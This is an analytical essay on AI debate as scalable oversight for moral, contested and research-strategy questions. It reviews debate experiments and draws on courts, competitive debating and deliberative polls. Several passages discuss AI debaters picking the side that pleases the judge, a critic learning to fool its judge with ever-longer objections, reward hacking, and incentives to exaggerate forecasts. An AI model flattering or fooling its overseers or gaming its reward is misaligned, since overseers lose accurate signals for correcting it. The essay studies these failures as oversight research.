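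To separate the two explanations, experimenters could pick questions on which two models disagree and have both argue the same side against the same opponent. Each model would believe in the assigned side on about half of the questions. If the model that believed in its side won more often over many questions, the difference would be due to sincerity.

Another result in the study fits the simpler explanation. GPT-5-chat compared a debater's arguments for its own view with the same debater's arguments against it, without knowing which were which. It rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical and suggest that models may resemble human liars, who have to work harder and tell more elaborate stories. But the result is not very paradoxical if the debate judge already had an opinion, because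 a judge can think the case for the bribe was better argued and still rule against it.

The ratings matter for training. A developer might reward debaters for clarity and evidence instead of for winning, hoping to make the contest less about persuasion. In this experiment, that reward would have favoured arguments the debaters did not believe.

### The second speaker and the judge's own view

In five of the six pairs of models, the second speaker won far more than half of the pair's 290 sequential debates. Carro and colleagues attribute this advantage to the second speaker's chance to answer its opponent's latest statement and have the last word.

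Part of the second speaker's advantage may also come from the first speaker's wrong idea of its audience. The first speaker chose its side to please the judge described to it, and so often abandoned its own view. The real judge never saw that description and was told to be objective. The second speaker had to take the remaining side, which was often the one the models had favoured before the debate.

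The judge was 78% to 86% consistent over repeated rulings. The number of wins in the simultaneous debates also suggests that the side mattered more than the debater. Carro and colleagues report 185 decisive contests, in which one model came out ahead after both had argued each side. Six pairs of models and 145 questions make 870 contests, so if the 185 covers all of them, nearly four in five were ties. A tie usually means that the same answer won regardless of which model defended it.

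Nobody asked the judge for its opinion before the debates, so it is unclear how much the arguments changed its verdicts. Its rulings varied most in consultancy, which may mean that an opponent helped it keep its initial view. Without an answer key, an experimenter can't tell whether a judge that did so was resisting manipulation or ignoring good arguments.

The study therefore provides evidence about how models behave as debaters on moral questions, but it cannot show that debate leads to better moral verdicts. It also provides no evidence about human judges, because an AI model did all the judging. The experimenters could have partly measured accuracy, since some of the questions have answers that few people dispute. They could have counted how often a debater persuaded the judge to approve of the bribe, and reported the genuine dilemmas separately.

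### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues used human judges and a subject on which people have strong opinions, but their questions have checkable answers. They took 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific articles. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking aerosols.

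From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge first said whether a claim was true. The judge then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and finally answered again. After quality checks, 448 sessions of each kind remained. The share of right answers before and after each session was as follows:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
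|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Mainstream judges were therefore 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

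Among mainstream judges, much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from keeping those who were already right from changing their minds. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a mainstream judge started out right and the consultant argued for a false answer, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and someone who always says "50%" gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than if they had always said "50%", and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

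The two groups of judges started out almost equally accurate, so their general attitudes to COVID-19 made little difference to how well they judged particular claims. The study is therefore a fairly weak test of whether debate can overcome a deep conviction. It is an even weaker guide to value questions, because two judges may agree on every claim about masks and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

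Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges for the claims about climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges given a description of a person's background and beliefs were right in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a description. Rahman and colleagues see such judges as promising supervisors for advanced models. Their higher accuracy is a good reason to prefer them on factual claims, but on a moral question, how well they imitate people would matter more, and the descriptions did not help them do this after debates.

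### Human judges and unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the experimenters avoided topics that people have strong opinions about. They chose ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, including quantum computers, mirror-image versions of biological molecules, and embryo models grown without sperm or egg. They wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subtopics. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the country only funded research on such flights and then lost interest. No outside expert checked the statements.

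Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About 500 people took part in five experiments, and each judged only one exchange, so no one could learn from earlier debates. The p-values below, corrected for the number of tests, give the probability of a result at least this strong if the exchange had no effect.

| What people read or did | People | Right before | Right after | p |
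|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| A debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The only significant gain in the table depends on 23 people who changed their minds, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. People who read the same kind of debate and then had a discussion improved less. The first three groups together went from about 48% right to 59%. The group with the largest gain also started well below the 50% that guessing would produce. Some of its members may have been unlucky guessers who would have done better on a second guess without reading anything.

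Of the 92 people in that group, 45 began with a false general belief about the technology. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after the debate, so most were still wrong. The gains were not statistically significant for these 45 alone, or for the 47 who began with a true belief. People who were unsure of their first answer seemed to gain about four points more than confident people, but that difference was not significant either.

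Consultancy did not improve accuracy but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. This is some evidence that an opponent protects judges from overconfidence, which would also be valuable on moral questions. However, the overconfidence was detectable only because the statements had known answers.

### The missing experiment

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the 2025 study of moral questions as the only debate experiment on subjective questions. That study used an AI model as the judge, so if that account is complete, nobody has yet published an experiment in which people judge two AI systems debating a moral question.

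Carro, who led both studies, and her co-authors left such questions out of the 2026 one because a change in a judge's moral view after a debate would not show that the judge's judgment had improved, and therefore would not show that the verdicts were a better signal for training. They think subjective questions need other measures, such as bias and fairness, and plan a separate paper on them.

### Whether results on checkable tasks carry over

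Most of what is known so far about people and models as judges of debates comes from questions with checkable answers. Two studies from 2024 suggested that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate helped judges who could not read the text under discussion. Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

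A moral debate is closer to the case that Kenton and colleagues found less promising. In a dispute over whether a teacher should overlook cheating, neither debater can quote from a document that the judge hasn't seen. Carro and colleagues concede that their debaters knew little more than their judge, and say that a knowledge gap is very hard to create for moral reasoning. A superhuman debater might still notice considerations that no judge would think of, but current experiments do not test this.

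*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the judge checked the critic's claims and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three of the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge met both conditions, and debate helped in all three. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge and made no difference.

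A developer with an answer key can measure beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge. Nobody can do this for the two immigration policies, because there is no answer key showing which policy is fairer, so neither model can be scored on how often it recognises the fairer one. The paper treats transfer to questions without a checkable answer as a hypothesis for further work to test.

The strongest recent result for debate also comes from questions with checkable answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% when it trained against a critic and 72.6% when it trained alone, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell when the model trained alone. This stability would be especially useful on value questions, where a developer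 has no answer key and so would not know when to stop training.

The researchers got this result only after limiting critiques to 150 words, because in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict it. On a value question, a developer would notice a critic that always won, but it would be much harder to notice two debaters who each fooled the judge half the time. The researchers detected fooling by comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key, which value questions don't have.

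The researchers warn that results may differ for value judgments, because a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when there is no objective truth to check them against. They say the most critical open question is whether the results transfer to questions without a checkable answer. Carro and colleagues' results do not answer it, because the team prompted existing models and did not train them to debate. Training would probably strengthen the models' habit of choosing whichever side suits the judge.

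Current models may also be unable to sustain a long debate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says that when models reason back and forth in a slightly adversarial way, their accuracy falls after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He was speaking of models in general and did not mention moral questions.

All three experiments on moral or contested subjects gave each debater only three turns. In the 2025 study of moral questions, a whole debate ran to about 1,200 words. In the coding and logic tasks, rebuttals added nothing measurable to the critic's opening statement. This is unsurprising because a single counterexample can show that a program is wrong. Moral disagreements rarely end that quickly. In the immigration debate, it could take several exchanges just to establish that the two sides agree about wages and disagree about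 how much a would-be migrant's interests should count.

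## Evidence from courts, competitive debating and deliberative polls

Experimenters have hardly tested AI debate on moral questions, but people have long used organised argument to settle contested ones. Courts provide evidence on whether parties with opposed interests bring out information that a neutral investigator would miss. Debating competitions provide evidence on how arguing for an assigned side affects the debaters. Deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a few days discussing an issue, provide evidence on how balanced argument affects the people who judge it.

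All of them differ from AI debate in ways that limit the comparison:

| | Courts | Competitive debating | Deliberative polls | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of the two sides | Often unequal | Roughly matched after the early rounds | Experts chosen for balance | Equal in self-play |
| Choice of side | Follows from the dispute | Random | No sides | Free in the 2018 rules, assigned in most experiments |
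| Appeal | To a higher court | None | None | None in the 2018 rules |
| Public accountability | Open hearings, and judges usually give reasons | Adjudicators explain their ranking | Organisers publish the overall results | None for a model that judges training debates |
| Usually in dispute | Facts, and how the law applies to them | Policy | Policy | Anything |

### Why opposed interests bring out information

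*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, parties may withhold information, but the decision maker can verify whatever they reveal. If she already knows what there is to find out and what each party wants, she may not need competition. She can assume the worst about anything a party leaves out, so a party gains nothing by withholding information. If she is naive or badly informed, competition does not generally protect her. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and sophistication.

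Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure as a requirement that someone want the truth known, whatever it is. In a debate about a congestion charge, Alice gains if the judge learns that the charge cuts traffic, and Bob gains if the judge learns that it does not, so one of them will always produce the traffic counts. The condition fails when the debaters defend two immigration policies that are equally bad for migrants, because neither gains by mentioning the harm.

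Opposed interests may also make people look harder for information. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued this in 1999, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out their model in a simple form. Suppose a city has a small congestion charge and can raise it, abolish it or leave it alone. There may be a good argument for raising it and, independently, one for abolishing it. Searching for either argument costs K and succeeds with probability x. If only one argument turns up, the city acts on it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the city leaves the charge alone, as it does if neither turns up. Nobody can prove how hard anyone searched, so the city can only pay people according to its decision.

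Let the city hire Alice to look for the argument for raising the charge and pay her w if it does so. This happens if she finds her argument and Bob, who is looking for the opposite one, does not find his. She will therefore search if

x(1 − x)w ≥ K

If x is 0.4 and K is 12, a reward of 50 is enough. Each advocate's expected pay is 0.24 × 50 = 12, which just covers her costs, and the city spends 24 on average on the two advocates together.

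If the city instead hires one neutral investigator to look for both arguments, it has to reward her for a change in either direction, because she could bring about "leave it alone" by doing nothing. If she looks for one argument, her chance of a reward is 0.4. If she looks for both, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, because she gets no reward if she finds both. The second search adds only 0.08 to her chance, so the city has to offer a reward of 150 to cover that search's cost of 12. Her expected pay is then 72, while the two searches cost her 24. If x, the chance that a search succeeds, is one half or more, the second search doesn't raise her chance of a reward, and no reward of this kind will make her look for both arguments.

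A single AI adviser trained to bring users to a definite decision would have the same reason to stop after finding one side's arguments, but two debaters would not. This argument for debate holds even if nobody lies.

Beniers and colleagues note that if Bob finds his argument early, Alice can no longer win and can only restore a draw. She will stop searching unless the city also pays for draws. They suggest having the advocates search in turn, so that the city can set the later advocate's reward after seeing what the earlier one found. In a debate that only names a winner, a side that is far behind may also have little reason to keep searching. A developer could give Bob a reason to continue by rewarding him for moving the judge from 90% confidence in Alice's answer to 60%.

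The model assumes that nobody can forge an argument, that everyone can recognise one, and that an argument on one side cancels an argument on the other. These assumptions suit traffic counts, but in a dispute about whether fairness outweighs saved time, both debaters may know every argument from the start, and their disagreement is about whether opposing arguments cancel.

Economists disagree about whether two advocates always do better than a neutral investigator, even on questions of fact. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compares the adversarial procedure with the inquisitorial one, in which the judge investigates for herself. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the investigating judge is, on average, as well informed as the two parties together. One reason is that the judge in an adversarial procedure can put the burden of proof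 on the side that would find evidence more easily, and count its silence against it.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither regime is always better. In their model, the adversarial judge works from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side, while the neutral investigator averages the evidence. Suppose a charge costs nine low-paid drivers £5 a week and a tenth driver £45. One debater presents the tenth driver and the other presents one of the nine. A judge who splits the difference would put the average cost at £25, when it is £9. In a debate about values, the judge may likewise base her sense of what is at stake on the two most striking cases.

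### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in the laboratory

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on court procedure and collected them in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, some participants first saw a series of earlier cases that led them to expect the defendant in a new case to be in the wrong. This expectation pushed verdicts towards guilt when one person presented all the evidence, but had much less influence when two opposing advocates presented the same evidence. This is encouraging for debates about values, because judges usually arrive with an opinion. But Thibaut and Walker had created the bias minutes earlier, and a lifelong conviction about immigration is probably much harder to shift.

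In another experiment, law students acting as lawyers could pay to uncover facts about a case. Students who represented one client searched harder than neutral investigators when their early facts went against that client. Opposed interests produced more searching, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model would later predict, but they also made the weaker side's case look stronger than the full set of facts would have. If AI debaters behave the same way, debates will tend to make questions look closer than they are. A judge could mistake a lopsided moral question for a dilemma because the debater with the worse case worked harder.

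Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two co-authors compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in 2000, using disputes in which one party knew a hidden fact. If the opponent did not suspect the fact, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often. If the opponent had a hint of it, the adversarial procedure did better, because the opponent knew what to ask about. Two copies of one AI model have the same information, so a debate between them resembles the version that favoured the adversarial procedure. The judge benefits only if the opponent can reveal the fact, as it can with a document or a statistic.

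Questions of value are more like the trials in which no decisive fact emerges. Shin's model predicts that adversarial and inquisitorial judges will differ systematically in how they decide such cases, and *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) tested this prediction with laboratory data. The parallel is still loose, because a judge can suspect a party who produces no evidence of hiding something, whereas two debaters who can't say how much a migrant's interests should count may have nothing to hide.

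Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003) reports that experimental subjects given a choice always prefer adversarial procedures, whichever system their own country uses. People might therefore accept a verdict from AI debate more readily than one from a single AI adviser. That would help a city council that has to keep working with the losing side, but people can also prefer a procedure that gives worse answers.

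### Unequal lawyers, cross-examination and appeals

A court's verdict can depend on which lawyer the defendant gets. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where courts assigned about one in five defendants who could not afford a lawyer to public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers, almost at random. Compared with the private lawyers, public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% and the expected time served by 24%. Demougin and Deffains's *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* presents a model in which the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state can control all the spending on investigation, whereas spending under the adversarial procedure depends on what each party can afford.

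Self-play removes most of this inequality, which is one of AI debate's clearest advantages over courts. But one side's case may still be easier to argue. For example, an opponent of a congestion charge can appeal to freedom in one sentence, while a supporter may need a paragraph about bus fares. Two copies of one model also share blind spots, whereas lawyers from different firms may notice different things.

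Lawyers can win without producing evidence of their own by making the other side's witness look unreliable. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model cross-examination as an imperfect test of whether a party has withheld evidence, which some honest parties fail. If the court already has the evidence, cross-examination alone shifts some errors from one party to the other but leaves the error rate unchanged. Verdicts get worse overall, however, because parties who expect to lose this way invest less in finding evidence. If the party's own lawyer can then ask further questions, errors become rarer for any given evidence, but the parties still have less reason to search.

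This suggests that AI debaters should not be able to end a debate with an accusation. If Bob accuses Alice of exploiting the judge's patriotism, Alice needs a turn to reply, or the judge needs to question her.

Courts also allow appeals. A party who knows that the judge made a mistake is more likely to think an appeal worth the cost, so the cases that reach higher courts contain more errors than average. A developer could copy this by letting the losing debater appeal to a larger panel and penalising it if the panel upholds the verdict. On questions of fact, the debater would appeal when it thought the judge had misread the evidence. On value questions, it would also appeal when it expected the panel's values to differ from the judge's. The panel would then overturn verdicts that were not mistakes by the judge's own standards, so the developer has to decide beforehand whose values should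 count.

Judges face public criticism, and their written reasons bind later courts to some extent. When a model rules on millions of training debates, no public or later court reads its rulings. Its developer could publish a sample of the value debates with the verdicts and reasons, so that outsiders could at least check whether the model treats similar cases alike.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

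Lawyers and AI debaters often argue for positions they did not choose. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied whether arguing for an assigned position changes what people believe, in *Self-Persuasion*. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare for a debate of about an hour. The proposition argued for a motion, such as that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement, and the opposition argued against it.

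Before and after each debate, participants estimated the probability of factual statements that would help one side. They also estimated the chance that the proposition would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. Correct estimates could win them cash. The sides held identical beliefs about the facts at the start of the tournament, but gaps soon opened between them:

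| Gap between proposition and opposition | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the proposition will win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Money for the proposition's cause, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps (not significant) | 0.20 steps |

Only the two online tournaments asked about confidence afterwards, and the gap there was already 6.9 points before the debates, so confidence rose by less than the table suggests. On average, an hour of hearing the other side did not bring the debaters' views closer together. They had paid some attention to their opponents, since they could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. On the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its earlier size.

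More experienced debaters were less biased on only one measure, factual beliefs. The gap was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating and 10 points among the others. Both groups were equally biased in their confidence in their own side. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The adjudicators, who had no side to defend, predicted the bias and answered the factual questions slightly more accurately than the debaters.

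Of these measures, the donations come closest to a question of value, and the assigned side changed them least. Political leanings mattered more. Before the debate, debaters whose leanings matched the proposition gave about 0.4 steps more to its cause. The assigned side's weaker effect on donations might mean that defending a side changes people's view of the facts more easily than what they care about. It might also reflect the survey, in which the donation question came last and was the most complicated.

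Arguing a side in one debate does not affect an AI debater's beliefs in the next unless training changes the model. If the developer assigns sides at random, the model argues both sides of each question about equally often, and the effects on its beliefs may roughly cancel. Letting the model choose its side is riskier, because a model that keeps choosing the side judges like will practise that side's arguments far more. The human debaters' bias came partly from thinking of more arguments for their own side and failing to allow for this. A developer could ask the model for its own answers to a set of moral questions before and after debate training, using fresh wording, and check whether they had moved towards the sides that won.

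Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored slightly higher when their earlier beliefs matched their assigned side, though the evidence was borderline. Models in the 2025 experiment on moral questions also did better when they argued for the side they agreed with. In both cases the judges may simply have shared the debaters' opinion.

### Answering every point and speaking last

In many competitions, judges penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered. Debaters in some American formats therefore speak extremely fast, to make more arguments than their opponents have time to answer. Irving and colleagues reject this penalty for AI debate, because debates stay short if a debater can win by refuting a single point.

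Their rule works if a conclusion depends on every step, as a proof does, but many moral conclusions rest on several independent reasons. Suppose a congestion charge has five benefits, each worth 2 units to the judge, and a cost of 7. If Bob refutes one benefit, the other four add up to 8, so the charge is still worth having, yet the rule could give him the win. The competitive norm handles this case better, but it rewards whoever raises the most points. A compromise would require Bob to show that the conclusion fails without the point he refuted. He would then have to refute two benefits, and Alice would gain nothing by adding trivial ones.

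The debating tournaments that Schwardmann and colleagues studied assign the speaking order at random, and organisers usually rotate teams through the positions because they expect the order to matter. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of order in their experiment with handwritten digits. When the judge saw six pixels, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time if it moved first and 81.5% if it moved second. When the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time moving first and 90.4% moving second. Committing both sides to a position may therefore do as much for fairness as rotating the order. On a value question, the commitment would have to include the weights, so that Alice could not value the unfairness of the charge at 6 minutes at the start of the debate and at 2 by the end.

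### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had good conditions for thinking. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite them to meet for a few days. Beforehand, participants receive briefing materials that have been checked for balance by an advisory group whose members hold opposing views. They discuss the issue in small, randomly mixed groups, where trained moderators keep anyone from dominating. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree. At the end, everyone privately answers the original survey again. The groups don't vote or have to reach a consensus.

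Fishkin and his colleagues held *America in One Room* near Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment, while a control group answered the same questions without deliberating. Participants moved towards the other party on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some expensive proposals, such as giving every newborn a government bond. Republicans and Democrats also felt more warmly towards each other.

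A follow-up a year later found that the deliberators still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. The finding is weaker evidence that the policy views people formed over the weekend lasted, since a person can stay interested in politics and still return to her old opinion about immigration.

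Deliberative polls are the most useful of the three institutions for studying a judge's values, because they measure participants' own opinions. They show that a few days of balanced discussion can change answers on value questions far more than correcting a single fact did in earlier survey experiments. They don't show whether the new opinions are better, or how much of the change came from learning facts. A developer who wants to compare an hour's debate with longer reflection could use a deliberative poll in place of months of reading. One random group would judge AI debates on a policy while another spent a weekend deliberating about it. The organisers' choice of briefing materials and experts would influence the comparison.

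### Group polarization

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives reasons to expect the opposite of Fishkin's result. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he reviews evidence that people who deliberate together tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view most of them already held. With David Schkade and Reid Hastie, he later tested this on 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each small group came from one city and discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave privately afterwards.

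Sunstein argues that people shift towards a group's prevailing view partly because they want the other members' approval and partly because they hear an unbalanced set of arguments. If eight members of a group favour a policy, two oppose it, and each offers one new argument, everyone hears eight arguments for the policy and two against.

Deliberative polls counter both effects. Random mixing and balanced briefing even out the arguments, while moderators and private answers reduce the pressure to conform. The Colorado groups, by contrast, had like-minded members, and the experimenters asked them to reach a consensus if they could. The two findings are therefore compatible, though these studies don't show which feature of the polls matters most.

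AI debate should protect a judge from unbalanced arguments, since Bob gets as much time as Alice however unpopular his side is, but it does not stop judges from influencing each other. A developer who wants a panel to deliberate after a value debate would do better to mix people with different outlooks and collect their verdicts privately. A panel made of copies of one model is more like a group from a single city, whatever arguments it has heard.

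## Debate as supervision for research directions and strategy

Someone choosing a research programme or a business strategy has to judge how an untried option would turn out, whereas a court rules on something that has already happened and a deliberative poll asks people what they want. She learns the result late, and only for the option she chose. Even then, experts may disagree about the choice, because a project can fail through a bad idea or a weak team.

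Researchers call skill at choosing research directions and strategies "research taste." *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. To train an AI system in research taste, a developer has to reward it for choosing a good direction before anyone knows which direction is good.

### How much research AI systems now do

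AI companies already hand much of their own research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks step by step. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. An agent's hour may achieve much less than a person's. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output.

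Agents also need help with longer tasks. Over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI measured success only on tasks whose outcome it could determine, so the figures leave out the work that is hardest to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes a later update, in which unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments.

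Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, but people were still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

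These figures come from the companies themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had copies of Claude rate how automated each task was. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Still, both companies report the same gap. If agents start to choose research directions too, they will need to be trained for it, and the obvious training signal is human approval.

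### How reliably people judge research

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, this means each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the same conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

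Committees choosing at random would disagree on 37 or 38 papers in 100, so the reviewers' decisions were not purely random. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that review scores predicted citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that reviewers may also struggle to rank several competent proposals.

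Reviewers of grant applications have a harder job, because they see a plan but no results. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation and found that funding depended to a significant extent on which reviewers a proposal happened to get. In a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. But the institutes had eventually funded all 25, so the study shows only that reviewers could not rank strong applications. It did not test whether they would spot a hopeless one.

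Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers. The sample is also small, though a run with a different model on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

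The agents also had AI reviewers, which are more relevant to debate. Over about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. This suggests that an AI opponent can often find what is wrong with research, but that the judge may have to work out which objections are serious. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

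AI systems do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. On Sherburn's eight research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Automated researchers at Anthropic found a method that reduced failures on safety benchmarks more than experienced researchers' ideas did. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) similarly reports that research by 900 agents in 35 laboratories was rigorous but less novel than people's.

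### A debate over two proposals

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two year-long projects for catching AI systems that lie. Alice argues for a detector that reads a model's activations, and Bob argues for a large collection of test conversations in which a model would gain by lying.

Each debater first commits to dated forecasts. Alice gives a 60% chance that, within six months, the detector will catch at least 80% of the lies told by a model it was not built for. Bob makes similar forecasts about his tests.

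Each then attacks the opponent's weakest forecast, one that looks overconfident and that the opponent's case depends on. Bob picks Alice's 60% and has to give his own figure. He says 20%, because earlier detectors stopped working on unfamiliar models. Alice replies that each of those detectors learned from a single model, and hers will learn from ten.

The judge estimates how likely the disputed forecast is to come true, say 35%, and decides which project to fund. She also has to decide how much a working detector would be worth compared with better tests, which may be a value crux.

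Six months later the laboratory scores the forecasts. It can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The lower score wins. If the detector fails, Alice scores 0.36 and Bob 0.04. If it works, Alice scores 0.16 and Bob 0.64.

Let p be the true chance of success, a Alice's forecast and b Bob's. On average, Alice beats Bob by

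(b − p)² − (a − p)²

If p is 0.5, this is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 in her favour. Each debater does best by stating its real estimate. Comparing the two scores also avoids penalising either debater for a project's outcome being a toss-up.

The laboratory has to penalize inaccurate forecasts enough to outweigh the debaters' incentive to win. Suppose a debater whose project is funded earns 1 point minus the Brier score of its forecast, and a debater whose project is not funded earns nothing. Alice privately thinks her detector has a 30% chance of working. If she says so, she wins half of her debates and expects 0.5 × (1 − 0.21), or about 0.40 points. If she claims 60%, she wins 60% of them and expects 0.6 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.42 points, so she does better by exaggerating. If the laboratory triples the penalty, she expects about 0.19 points from honesty and 0.06 from exaggeration.

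A large penalty of this kind would also lead debaters who can choose a side to pick the predictable project. With the tripled penalty, a debater who wins with an honest 50% forecast earns 0.25 points, while one who wins with an honest 95% forecast earns 0.86. Comparing each debater's score with the opponent's avoids this problem, so it is the better rule.

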